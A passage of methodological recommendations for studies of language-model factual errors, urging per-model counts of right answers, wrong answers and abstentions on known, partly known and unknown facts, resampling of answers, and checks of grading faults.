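Studies could settle many of these disagreements by reporting nine counts for each model and question set: the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on known, partly known and unknown facts, under the prompt being tested. Readers could then calculate the error rate and the share, and see how they change when partly known facts or abstentions are counted differently. They can't do this for each model and question set if a study reports only pooled counts.

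Publishing the number of right answers out of all attempts on each question would be even more useful, because anyone could then apply a six-out-of-six, majority or one-right-answer test to the same data. Publishing the wrong answers as well would help to identify lucky guesses. For a test that allows many wordings, Kim and colleagues also recommend showing how the labels change as the number of wordings grows.

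Researchers should state how they chose the questions, whether the model's thinking was on, and how the prompts in the knowledge test differed from those that produced the errors. They should also sample new answers to the original prompt, since some answers will change even when the wording stays the same.

Finally, people should separately check random samples of errors from the known and unknown groups for faults in the grading and the answer key. The cost need not be prohibitive, since Calderon and colleagues say the full WikiProfile test costs about $500 for a frontier model and would be much cheaper with fewer samples or no multiple-choice questions.
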